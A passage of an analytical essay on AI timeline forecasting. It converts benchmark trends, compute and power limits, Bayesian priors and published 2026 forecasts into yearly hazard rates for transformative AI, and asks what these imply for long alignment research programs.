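*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the OpenAI and Google data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated AI's abilities. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that by September 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with 80% reliability. Naam's comparison implies that the corresponding figures for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. These large gaps partly reflect the 80% reliability requirement, and Naam acknowledges the objections that some tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

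In the threshold model, if AI is worse at real work than benchmarks suggest, the requirement is further away, which changes f and F. Only slow growth lowers L'(t). Naam argues that growth is also slow, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose far less between June and October than the forecasts implied. However, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Both results are possible if AI is getting better at long tasks faster than it is becoming reliable at short ones.

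Coding may also not be what holds research back. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review all the code. If AI research has the same bottleneck, a large coding uplift would increase L'(t) only slightly until AI could also choose experiments and judge the results.

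Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this by giving AI models eight open-ended research problems. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, ran the experiments. They recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. Efficiency by this measure has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

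By contrast, the models' final scores relative to the experts', ignoring how much computation each model used, have doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function, which real research usually lacks, the two models they tested lost about half their efficiency or more, although with only four problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. The researchers also checked 540 of the models' submissions for ideas with no precedent in the literature and found none. None of the human experts' submissions contained such an idea either, perhaps because the problems didn't require one. The result therefore doesn't prove that AI cannot do real research, although people sometimes cite results like it as proof.

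*TasteVal* leaves out the choice of which problems are worth working on. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an analysis of two case studies, similarly criticizes benchmarks in general for mostly testing AI on narrow problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

The evidence for some acceleration at the leading companies seems good, but the evidence for a doubling is much weaker. To see whether the acceleration will sustain itself, Jaffe and Sherburn applied their results to a 2026 model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, progress in algorithms sustains itself only if each extra point on the capabilities index increases the effective amount of research by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated 9%, without counting AI's skill at choosing experiments. Adding that skill takes the total past the threshold for most of the plausible range, but only if AI directs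 every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to people, progress sustains itself in the upper half of the range at best.

Below this threshold, AI raises L'(t) to a higher level, and the hazard rate rises in proportion. Above it, L'(t) keeps rising, and the hazard rate could climb steeply even for someone with a heavy-tailed belief. Ord doubts that L'(t) will keep rising like this. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026) summarises his view that even AI with the full range of human research skills might run into growing complexity or fundamental limits, so that progress flattens off.

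### Limits to scaling

L'(t) could also fall. According to a popular argument from early 2025, transformative AI would either arrive by about 2030 or become much less likely in each year after that. Compute had grown so fast largely because companies kept spending more on it. The computing clusters they were planning for 2028 would cost tens of billions of dollars. A tenfold increase in compute would cost hundreds of billions, and another would cost trillions, which no company could pay unless AI was already earning money on that scale.

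Physical limits pointed to the same period. AI chips were on course to use about 4% of US electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would use 40%. TSMC, the main chip manufacturer, could comfortably make five times as many AI chips, but making fifty times as many would be very hard. Better algorithms wouldn't make up the difference, because each discovery makes the next one harder and there are only so many talented researchers. On this argument, growth would slow between 2028 and 2032 unless AI could take over the research by then.

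In the threshold formula, the hazard rate at any given L is proportional to L'(t), so such a slowdown would halve the rate if it halved the yearly growth in factors of ten. With the exponential belief, going from 0.5 to 0.25 factors of ten a year lowers the rate from 5% to 2.5%. Effective compute would then grow by about 78% a year instead of tripling. With the uniform belief, a slowdown to 0.25 after ten years would lower the rate from 10% to 5%, where it started, and it would then begin to climb again.

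Suppose that effective compute grows by a factor of ten a year from January 2027 until the end of 2030, and by a quarter of an order of magnitude a year after that. Under the exponential belief, the hazard rate is 10% a year for the first four years and 2.5% a year for the next sixteen. Each period adds 0.4 to the cumulative hazard, so each reduces the chance of finishing before transformative AI by the same proportion. A four-year program has a 67% chance of finishing in time, and the mathematicians' twenty-year program has a 45% chance. A funder who assumed that the 10% rate would last would give the mathematicians a 14% chance.

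Data from 2026 don't yet show whether this slowdown is coming. On spending, *The Wire* relays an October TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. But in August the AI Futures Project's Brendan Halstead expected more investment in AI than he had in December 2025. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected in February that growth in both training compute and the human research workforce would slow, not counting any help from AI.

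Power is a limit on compute that forecasters can quantify. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026), up from about 485 in 2025, as Enlit World reported in April. The agency says that growth is limited by delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Electricity use would roughly double in five years, an increase of only 0.3 factors of ten. Training compute would increase by 3 factors of ten over the same period if it kept growing fourfold a year. The rest of that increase would have to come from more efficient chips and from giving the largest training runs a bigger share of total compute, which can't grow forever.

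AI systems that do research also use chips that could otherwise be used for training runs. Udinmwen reports that coding agents for the heaviest users at OpenAI cost up to $23,000 a day. If AI takes over more of the research, running it will take more computing power, so the feedback loop may reach the limits on chips and electricity sooner than it would with human researchers.

Ord worries that people don't write fast enough to supply the new data that AI developers need. A year's new books and scientific papers add little to what developers have already used. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own training material by attempting a problem many times and learning from the attempts that pass a check, and progress there has been very fast. Few other skills can be checked this way. Ord gives the example of running a café, where an AI learning by trial and error would first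 have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés. This limit affects some abilities much more than others, so a general index could keep rising quickly while AI remained poor at things that transformative AI needs.

None of this confirms or refutes the 2025 argument, which was about a slowdown between 2028 and 2032. Growth in effective compute hasn't visibly slowed so far, and progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up. The argument also left open the possibility that AI would do enough of the research to prevent the slowdown, which now looks more plausible than it did in 2025.

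Companies or governments might also deliberately slow AI development. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone using those forecasts to plan research would need to lower the hazard rate to allow for a deliberate slowdown.

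### Adding the chance of a breakthrough

If an unpredictable breakthrough could also produce transformative AI, independently of scaling, the hazard rates of the two routes add as before:

total hazard rate = b + f(L) × L'(t) / (1 − F(L)),

where b is the constant rate for breakthroughs.

Suppose b is 2% a year and scaling contributes another 5%, for a total of 7%. If AI doubles the growth of effective compute, the total rises to 12%. If the growth halves, the total falls by about a third, to 4.5%. If scaling stops, 2% remains. The breakthrough route therefore makes the total less sensitive to the factors discussed earlier, such as chips, power and AI research. Breakthroughs also make up a larger share of the total after a slowdown, rising from 29% to 44% if growth halves.

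The two routes are probably not independent. Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, so a shortage of chips would also reduce b, while AI that was good at research would raise it. Both changes would push the total hazard rate in the same direction as scaling does, so the rate would vary more than a simple sum of independent routes would.

The value of b also depends on whether scaling can work at all. Ord thinks that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, that may be a sign that AGI needs new conceptual breakthroughs. A forecaster who concluded this would cut the scaling term to almost nothing, even if effective compute were still growing fast, leaving b.

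## Why the estimated chance can fall while AI fails to arrive

Nobody knows the right hazard rate for transformative AI. A forecaster might think 2% a year and 15% a year are both reasonable guesses. Every year that passes without transformative AI is then some evidence for 2% over 15%.

Davidson illustrates this kind of learning with a red button. God has flipped a coin. If it landed heads, each press of the button has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, each press has a 1% chance. Before anyone presses the button, the estimated chance of a pop is 40.5%. Suppose someone presses it and hears nothing. Silence is much more likely after tails (99%) than after heads (20%), so the chance that the coin landed tails rises from 50% to 83%. The estimated chance of a pop on the next press therefore falls to 14%, even though the button itself has not changed.

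Forecasters don't know how hard it is to build AI. The true rate is the hazard rate they would use if they did. Their estimated rate is an average over the possible true rates, and it can fall while the true rate stays the same.

### Averaging over two rates

Suppose the forecaster gives equal odds to constant hazard rates of 2% and 15% a year. (These are continuous rates, equivalent to yearly chances of 2.0% and 13.9%.) The estimated rate today is the average, 8.5%. The chance of getting through t years without AI is the average of the chances under each rate:

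S(t) = ½ × exp(−0.02t) + ½ × exp(−0.15t).

The table compares this mixture with a constant rate of 8.5%.

| Years without AI | Probability that the true rate is 2% | Estimated rate | S(t), mixture | S(t), constant 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 66% | 6.5% | 69% | 65% |
| 10 | 79% | 4.8% | 52% | 43% |
| 15 | 88% | 3.6% | 42% | 28% |
| 20 | 93% | 2.9% | 36% | 18% |

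The second column comes from Bayes' rule. The chance of getting through ten years without AI is 82% if the true rate is 2%, and 22% if it is 15%. The forecaster started with equal odds on the two rates, so after ten years without AI the odds are 82 to 22 in favour of the lower one.

A twenty-year program is about twice as likely to finish in time under the mixture as under a constant 8.5% yearly chance. The mathematicians' program, which would be worth 30 units with no deadline, is worth 10.8 units under the mixture and 5.5 under the constant chance. Yet both forecasters would report the same hazard rate today.

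A forecaster who is unsure between 2% and 15% makes a mistake by using 8.5% for every year, even though 8.5% is their current estimate. Davidson illustrates the mistake with a character called Alex, who also has a red button. Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound. Alex never revises these odds, and so gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound. That implies a 58% chance of hearing something in the first three presses. But this contradicts Alex's belief that there is a 50% chance the button never works, which means the chance of ever hearing a sound can't be more than 50%.

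Nearly all of the mixture's 36% chance of twenty-year survival comes from the possibility that the true rate is 2%. Doubling the higher rate to 30% would lower twenty-year survival only to 34%, while doubling the lower rate to 4% would reduce it to 25%. For slow research such as a twenty-year program, it therefore matters much more how low the rate could plausibly be than whether the higher rate is 15% or 30%.

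### Hyperbolic discounting and the lowest rate

The same mathematics appeared earlier in research on impatience. In experiments, people generally discount the future at declining rates rather than at the single rate that a constant hazard would justify. They treat a delay from now to next year as much worse than a delay from year ten to year eleven. This pattern, called hyperbolic discounting, can look irrational.

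Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains a defence of it that Sozou put forward in 1998. A single rate makes sense only if people know the hazard rate, and usually they don't. Sozou gave the unknown rate an exponential distribution, so that low rates are the most likely and very high ones are possible but rare. If the average of that distribution is k, then averaging exp(−rate × t) over it gives

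S(t) = 1 / (1 + kt),

and the estimated hazard rate after t years is k / (1 + kt). Plotted against time, S(t) is a hyperbola. With k at 8.5%, it gives a 54% chance of getting through ten years and 37% for twenty, close to the figures for the two-rate mixture. It is also the curve behind the heavy-tailed belief about compute, for which the rate fell from 5% to 2.9% in fifteen years.

The idea covers many kinds of loss, such as a competitor eating an animal's food before the animal gets to it. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) extend Sozou's explanation to promises that people don't fully believe, and add the resulting discount to the one from ordinary impatience. For a funder with an ordinary discount rate of 2%, the two-rate mixture gives a total discount rate of 10.5% today and 4.9% after twenty years without AI.

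A funder who learns this way becomes more willing to start slow programs as years pass without transformative AI. Under the mixture, a fifteen-year program started today has to be 1.63 times as valuable as a five-year one to match it. After ten such years, a new fifteen-year program has to be only 1.34 times as valuable as a new five-year one. In the constant-rate model, this ratio never changes.

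Economists met the problem again when they tried to value the distant effects of climate change. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considered someone who must invest now without knowing what the interest rate will be in the far future. Weitzman's main point is that one should average the discount factors, which are what a future dollar is worth today, and not the rates. The effective rate at time t is then

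R(t) = the sum of w × r over all scenarios,

where r is the rate in a scenario and w is its weight. Each weight starts as the scenario's probability and then shrinks in proportion to the scenario's discount factor. High-rate scenarios shrink fastest, so R(t) drifts down towards the lowest rate that has any probability at all.

Weitzman also derived that if the rate in each scenario is constant, R(t) falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates, using the current weights. In the example of 2% and 15%, both rates are 6.5 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.065², or 0.0042, and the estimate falls by about 0.4 percentage points in the first year. After twenty years it is falling by only 0.1 points a year, because the forecaster is nearly sure that the rate is 2%. If the forecaster were certain of the rate, the variance would be zero and the estimate would not change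 with waiting.

In Weitzman's problem, the weights shift without anyone learning anything, because compound interest has shrunk the payoffs in the high-rate scenarios. With hazard rates, the same weights are the probabilities a forecaster gives each rate after t years without AI. Economists had two seemingly reasonable ways of handling uncertain interest rates that gave opposite results. Gollier and Weitzman (2009) showed that the two agree if people plan their consumption optimally and economists adjust the probabilities for risk, and that the long-run rate then declines towards its lowest possible value. Forecasters don't face this difficulty, because the rules of probability already require averaging the chance of survival over the possible rates.

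The lowest possible hazard rate might be zero. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody will ever build transformative AI, S(t) can never fall below 10%, no matter how long the program lasts.

### Laplace's rule and Davidson's repair

A forecaster also needs a way to choose the starting probabilities. The classic method for someone with no relevant knowledge is Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace imagined a person who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1) / (N + 2).

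AI poses the same problem, with failures in place of successes. By the end of 2020, researchers had gone 64 years without building AGI, counting from the end of 1956. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by 2036. Unfortunately, it also gives a 50% chance for 1957. Epoch AI points out that, under this rule, the scientists who founded the field at Dartmouth in 1956 should have expected a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Counting in months instead of years would have raised that to 99%.

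Laplace's approach goes wrong because it uses too little background knowledge. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* gives the example of someone who sees a month-old building and guesses that it will stand for about another month. The guess ignores that most buildings last for years, and Laplace's approach likewise ignores that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The report therefore keeps the approach but makes four of its assumptions adjustable.

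The most important input is the first-trial probability (ftp), the chance of success the forecaster would have given the first attempt. Under Laplace's rule, it is 50%. For a calendar year of research, Davidson preferred a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300.

The effect of later failures is simple to derive. Let p be the unknown chance of success per trial and let m be 1/ftp. In Davidson's standard version, the starting probability density for p is proportional to (1 − p)^(m − 2), which has an average of 1/m. Each failure multiplies the density by 1 − p, because that is how likely the failure was for a given p. After n failures, the density is proportional to (1 − p)^(m + n − 2). This has the same form as before, with m + n in place of m, so its average is

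chance on the next trial = 1 / (1/ftp + n).

With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the estimated yearly chance falls from 0.33% to 0.27% (1 in 364) after 64 failures, a small change for 64 years of evidence. A forecaster who began at 1 in 100 would be at 1 in 164 after the same 64 failures.

A forecaster who expects success to be rare learns little from a failure. Davidson compares two visitors to an unfamiliar country who see no rain for ten days. The one who first put the daily chance of rain at 1 in 2 lowers it to 1 in 12, while the one who started at 1 in 50 lowers it only to 1 in 60.

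The number of virtual successes controls how much failures lower the estimate. The forecaster behaves as if they had already seen that many successes before the first real trial, along with enough failures to match the ftp. The general formula divides n by this number, which the standard version sets to 1. With an ftp of 1 in 100, the estimate after 100 failures is 1 in 200 for 1 virtual success, 1 in 110 for 10, and 1 in 1,100 for 0.1. Davidson thought that 10 made the forecaster too stubborn and 0.1 made them too easily discouraged, and preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

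The remaining inputs are the start date, before which failures don't count, and the definition of a trial.

### How the definition of a trial changes the yearly rate

Davidson counted calendar years, growth in researcher-years and growth in compute as trials. The table gives the range of results for each type of trial, with the yearly rates calculated from the central column.

| What counts as a trial | AGI by 2036, low | Central | High | Average yearly rate, central |
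|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 0.3% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 0.5% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 1.0% |

Research fields typically grow by about 4% a year, so Davidson counted that much growth as one researcher-year trial. The number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, which makes about two and a half trials a year. Counting past years the same way gives about 160 failures by the end of 2020 instead of 64, which lowers the chance per trial from 1 in 364 to about 1 in 460. Two and a half trials a year at those odds give a yearly chance of about 0.54%, only twice the figure from counting each calendar year as one trial.

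For compute, Davidson assumed that 1% more researchers helps about as much as 5% more compute, so one trial is a 20% increase in compute. The largest system at the time was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train. In Davidson's middle forecast, the largest training run in 2036 would cost $1 billion, and computation would be a hundred times cheaper. That is about 55 trials in sixteen years, or 3.4 a year. GPT-4, released in 2023, used roughly 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is already 23 trials. The central compute figure was also higher because Davidson gave half the weight to a late start date, when developers could first afford as much computation as a human brain performs.

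Davidson combined the three definitions by giving each an initial weight of 30%, with the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then updated the weights on the evidence, as with the coin and the button, so definitions that had made AGI likely before 2020 lost weight. This produced the central estimate of 8% by 2036. Epoch AI reports that the same curve reaches about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. That implies a chance of only 0.2% a year after 2050, less than half the average rate up to 2036. Part of the decline comes from learning from failure, and the rest from Davidson's assumption that growth in researchers and compute would slow after 2036.

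If forecasters allow that AGI may be impossible, starting out more optimistic can lower their estimate of the chance that it arrives soon. Suppose someone initially gives AGI a 20% chance of being impossible. With a first-trial probability (ftp) of 1 in 300, 64 years without AGI raise that chance only to 23%. With an ftp of 1 in 10, they raise it to 67%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.9%, compared with 7.9% for an ftp of 1 in 50. The optimist expected AGI long ago and concludes from its absence that it probably can't be built.

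### Was there a first trial?

One objection is that the first trial, with 1950s computers, had no real chance of success, so its failure was uninformative. Davidson replies that the forecaster can choose a later start date, such as 1966 for someone who thinks the first ten years were hopeless. This is only a partial fix, as Davidson admits, because the chance would have risen gradually rather than jumped in 1966.

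The same complaint could support an earlier start date. People have been trying to automate their work since ancient times, so one could argue for starting in 5000 BC. With an ftp of 1 in 300, that would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%. Davidson answers that technology advanced far less in a year in ancient times than it does in a year today, so an ancient year shouldn't count as a full trial. Weighting the years by progress turns the seven millennia before 1956 into about 139 trials and gives 3.1%. Starting in 2000 gives 4.8%. So for someone with a low ftp, the choice among reasonable start dates makes little difference.

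By the end of 2026, AI will have failed to arrive in each of the 70 calendar years since 1956. With one virtual success, the formula then can't give a yearly chance above 1 in 71, or 1.4%, even to someone who began almost certain of immediate success. Anyone who now estimates 5% a year therefore needs either a much later start date or evidence from outside the framework, such as what current systems can do. The long record of failure isn't much of an argument against them, because they have already decided that most of it is irrelevant.

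The other main complaint is about the reference classes, the groups of past cases that Davidson used to choose the ftp. There were four:

- Ambitious goals of established scientific fields. Davidson listed eleven that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years, and acknowledged the selection bias in a list of successes.
- Technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson counted two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, which suggested an ftp below about 1 in 130.
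- Other transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. These put a cap on the ftp, since it would be strange to predict success for most of them within a decade.
- Notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution in any year.

It isn't clear that AGI belongs with any of these. Reviewers suggested alternatives, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Davidson replied that the choice is subjective, that reasonable people could differ by a factor of three or more, and that several weak comparisons are still better than Laplace's 50%. A forecaster should give turning lead into gold a lower ftp, an earlier start date and a higher chance of being impossible.

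These replies support the method better than the specific estimate. An ftp of 1 in 1,000 gives a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036 and an ftp of 1 in 100 gives 8.9%, so the estimate depends mostly on the choice of reference class. Davidson acknowledges this and concludes, rightly it seems, that decades of failure couldn't by themselves push the 2036 estimate below about 5%. Anyone with a lower estimate must have thought from the start that AGI would take hundreds of years, or must be relying on other evidence.

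The framework also can't represent a forecaster who is confident of an upper limit. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AGI needs no more than 10^40 operations of training compute, and knows that it needs more than 10^20. Davidson's formula has such a long tail that it can fit these beliefs only by making AGI more likely than not by 10^23. Davidson recommends spreading the probability evenly over the factors of ten instead. The chance per factor of ten then rises with each failure, as it did for the uniform belief in the threshold model, because the forecaster knows roughly where the search must end. Failure lowers the estimate when the forecaster doesn't know how small the chance per trial is.

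### A rising rate of unknown size

Most forecasters should expect two opposing effects. Improvements in compute and algorithms push the hazard rate up, but each year without AI makes it more likely that the forecaster underestimated how hard the problem is, which pushes the estimated chance down. Demographers combine similar effects in frailty models. Everyone's risk of death rises with age, but frailer people tend to die sooner. The survivors are increasingly the robust ones, so the group's death rate rises more slowly than the risk of any person in it. A forecaster can apply the same model to possible worlds, treating those where AI is easy to build as the frail ones.

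Let h0(t) be the forecaster's best guess at the hazard rate at time t, and let H0(t) be that rate added up from now to time t. The true rate is Z × h0(t), where Z is an unknown scale factor with mean 1 and variance v. If AI is harder to build than the forecaster thinks, Z is below 1 and the true rate is lower than the best guess every year.

For any given Z, the chance of survival is exp(−Z × H0(t)). Averaging over a gamma distribution, a flexible family that includes Sozou's exponential, gives

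S(t) = (1 + v × H0(t))^(−1/v).

The hazard rate is the speed at which S(t) falls, as a fraction of S(t), so

h(t) = h0(t) / (1 + v × H0(t)).

Weitzman had earlier used the same distribution for uncertain interest rates. In *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (2009), he notes that this approach gives a declining rate that is a simple function of time.

Davidson's update is the special case in which the best guess never changes. Replacing h0 with the ftp and H0 with ftp × n turns the formula into 1 / (1/ftp + v × n). One virtual success therefore corresponds to v = 1, and half a virtual success to v = 2. With v = 1, the true rate has about a 5% chance of being less than a twentieth of the best guess and about a 5% chance of being more than three times the best guess. That is a lot of uncertainty, but probably not too much for transformative AI.

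Suppose the best guess is 3% a year now and grows at a continuous 10% a year, and v is 1.

| Years without AI | Best guess if the forecaster never learns | Estimated rate after learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 8.2% | 5.4% |
| 15 | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| 20 | 22.2% | 7.6% |
| 30 | 60.3% | 9.0% |

The estimated rate levels off towards 10%, even though the true rate keeps growing exponentially, whatever its scale. A twenty-year program has a 34% chance of finishing before AI arrives, but a forecaster who treats the best guess as certain would put it at 15%. Allowing for uncertainty about the scale raises the value of the mathematicians' program from 4.4 units to 10.3, but it raises a five-year program's chance of finishing only from 82% to 84%.

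Whether the estimate rises or falls at a given moment depends on a simple comparison. If the best guess grows at a rate g, the estimated rate changes by a proportion

g − v × h(t)

per year. Growth in compute and better algorithms supply g, and learning from non-arrival supplies v × h(t). A forecaster with an estimate of 5% and v = 1 needs the underlying rate to grow by 5% a year just to keep the estimate level. If it grows faster, the estimate rises until v × h(t) has caught up with g, which is why it levels off at g/v, or 10% in the example.

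The estimate can also fall while the true rate is rising. Suppose a forecaster starts at 15%, again with v = 1 and growth of 10% a year. After twenty years, the true rate is more than seven times what it was. But the forecaster's estimate has fallen to 10.5%, because twenty years without AI make it very probable that the true rate started far below 15%.

The fact that transformative AI has not arrived is only one kind of evidence, and often not the strongest. Forecasters also see how fast AI systems are improving. In 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier for this reason, even as another year passed without transformative AI. The frailty formula has no term for such evidence, so a forecaster has to change h0 or v by hand.

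Someone who already has a probability for every arrival date shouldn't apply the formula. Those probabilities should already include the possibility that AI is much harder than expected, and dividing f(t) by S(t) gives the estimated rate directly. The formula is for someone who starts from a single rising curve, perhaps one extrapolated from compute, and isn't sure how high the curve should be.

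## What published forecasts imply about the yearly chance

Forecasters rarely publish a hazard rate. Most of them give a few dates, with the chance that AI will have arrived by each. Two such figures are enough to calculate the average hazard rate between the dates. Since S(t) = exp(−H(t)), the cumulative hazard at any date is −ln S(t), and the amount added between two dates is ln(S1/S2). Here S1 is the chance that AI hasn't arrived by the earlier date, and S2 is the chance that it hasn't arrived by the later one. Dividing by the time between them gives

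average rate = ln(S1/S2) / years between the dates.

Ord published his probability distribution for the arrival of transformative AI in March 2026. He gave a 10% chance that it arrives within 3 years, about 20% within 5, a median of 2038, and a 90% chance within 100 years. The table shows the yearly chances these figures imply, with 2038 counted as twelve years away.

| Period | S at the start | S at the end | ln(S1/S2) | Years | Average rate |
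|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 to 2029 | 100% | 90% | 0.105 | 3 | 3.5% |
| 2029 to 2031 | 90% | 80% | 0.118 | 2 | 5.9% |
| 2031 to 2038 | 80% | 50% | 0.470 | 7 | 6.7% |
| 2038 to 2126 | 50% | 10% | 1.609 | 88 | 1.8% |

These are continuous rates, so the larger ones below are well above the matching yearly chances. For example, a rate of 40% means a yearly chance of 33%.

The same figures give the survival probability, S, for dates that Ord didn't mention. S is 80% after five years and then falls by 6.7% a year, to 57% after ten. It is 50% after twelve years and then falls by 1.8% a year, to 43% after twenty. The constant rate calculated earlier from Ord's estimate for a book gave 64% after ten years and 41% after twenty. A ten-year program therefore has worse odds under Ord's full forecast than under the constant rate, because the hazard rises while the program is running.

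The 43% twenty-year survival probability is probably too high, because it assumes an implausibly sudden drop in the yearly rate from 6.7% to 1.8% in 2038. If the rate instead falls from 2038 in inverse proportion to the time since March 2026, it is 6.3% in 2038, 3.8% in 2046 and 0.8% in 2126. This curve also fits Ord's median and his 90% figure, but it gives a twenty-year survival probability of 34%. A twenty-year program that would be worth 30 units with no deadline is worth 13 units if the survival probability is 43% and 10 if it is 34%.

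### Forecasts from March to August 2026

Kokotajlo expects powerful AI sooner than Ord does, though his forecast is for a different event, which the AI Futures Project calls top-expert-dominating AI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In March, Ord divided Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term: a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The terms end in January 2029, 2033 and 2037, so the average rates are 12%, 17% and 11% a year. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that such AI is more than 25 years away, which implies about 6% a year from 2037 to 2051.

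In a reply to Ord's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave the full automation of AI research and development perhaps a 25% chance of happening within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. These forecasts imply a yearly chance of 12% in the first half of the five years and 16% in the second.

In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. These forecasts imply that the yearly rate falls from 27% before 2030 to 14% after. The group's model, run with Halstead's estimates, had produced 70% and nearly 90%, but Halstead thought this was too confident and took about ten points off each. Without that adjustment, the later rate would have been about 22%, so the size of the fall partly reflects Halstead's judgement of what the model leaves out.

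The slowest forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. Between 20 April and 11 May, panelists forecast whether and when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

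The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' three dated figures have to be multiplied by 0.8, which gives 20%, 40% and 60%. The yearly chance then stays between 1.7% and 2.7%. Without this step, it would appear to climb from 2.2% to 4.6% by 2065, and AGI would appear certain to arrive by 2100. The adjusted rates are still approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another.

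| Forecast | Event | Average rate in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 12% to 2029, 17% to 2033, 11% to 2037, 6% to 2051 |
| Greenblatt, March | Full automation of AI research and development | 12% for 2.5 years, then 16% for 2.5 years |
| Expert panel, April and May | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 1.7% to 2039, 2.6% to 2050, 2.7% to 2065, 2.0% to 2100 |
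| Halstead, August | Automated Coder | 27% to 2030, 14% to 2035 |

Averaging these rows would be a mistake because they forecast different events. Halstead's first rate is sixteen times the panel's, but an Automated Coder could exist for years before most of a panel agreed that AGI existed. Only Ord's forecast is about the alignment deadline itself, while the others are about events that might come before it. A planner who used Halstead's 27% as the hazard rate for slow research would be assuming that the theory becomes useless as soon as AI can replace programmers.

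People still disagree when they forecast the same event. In April, Redwood Research put the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little below 30%, or 13% a year. A month later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put it above 60%, or at least 35% a year. X-Risk Daily's newsletter item *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026) relays his forecast from a report in Axios.

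### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up led several people to change their forecasts within weeks. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts the most. Its November update concerns a superhuman AI researcher, which roughly means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human research team and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, which implies a rate of 29% a year. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it likely to arrive during 2027, which requires a rate of at least 61% a year.

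They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Kokotajlo's own figure in August had been 23%, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. The August figure works out to a 19% chance per year, and the low end of the new range works out to 38%.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, made a forecast closer to Ord's deadline. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 1 in 3 chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows development.

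The interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it plausible as early as 2027. He gave no probabilities for these dates. If "by 2030" means a better than even chance by the end of that year, the yearly rate is at least 17%.

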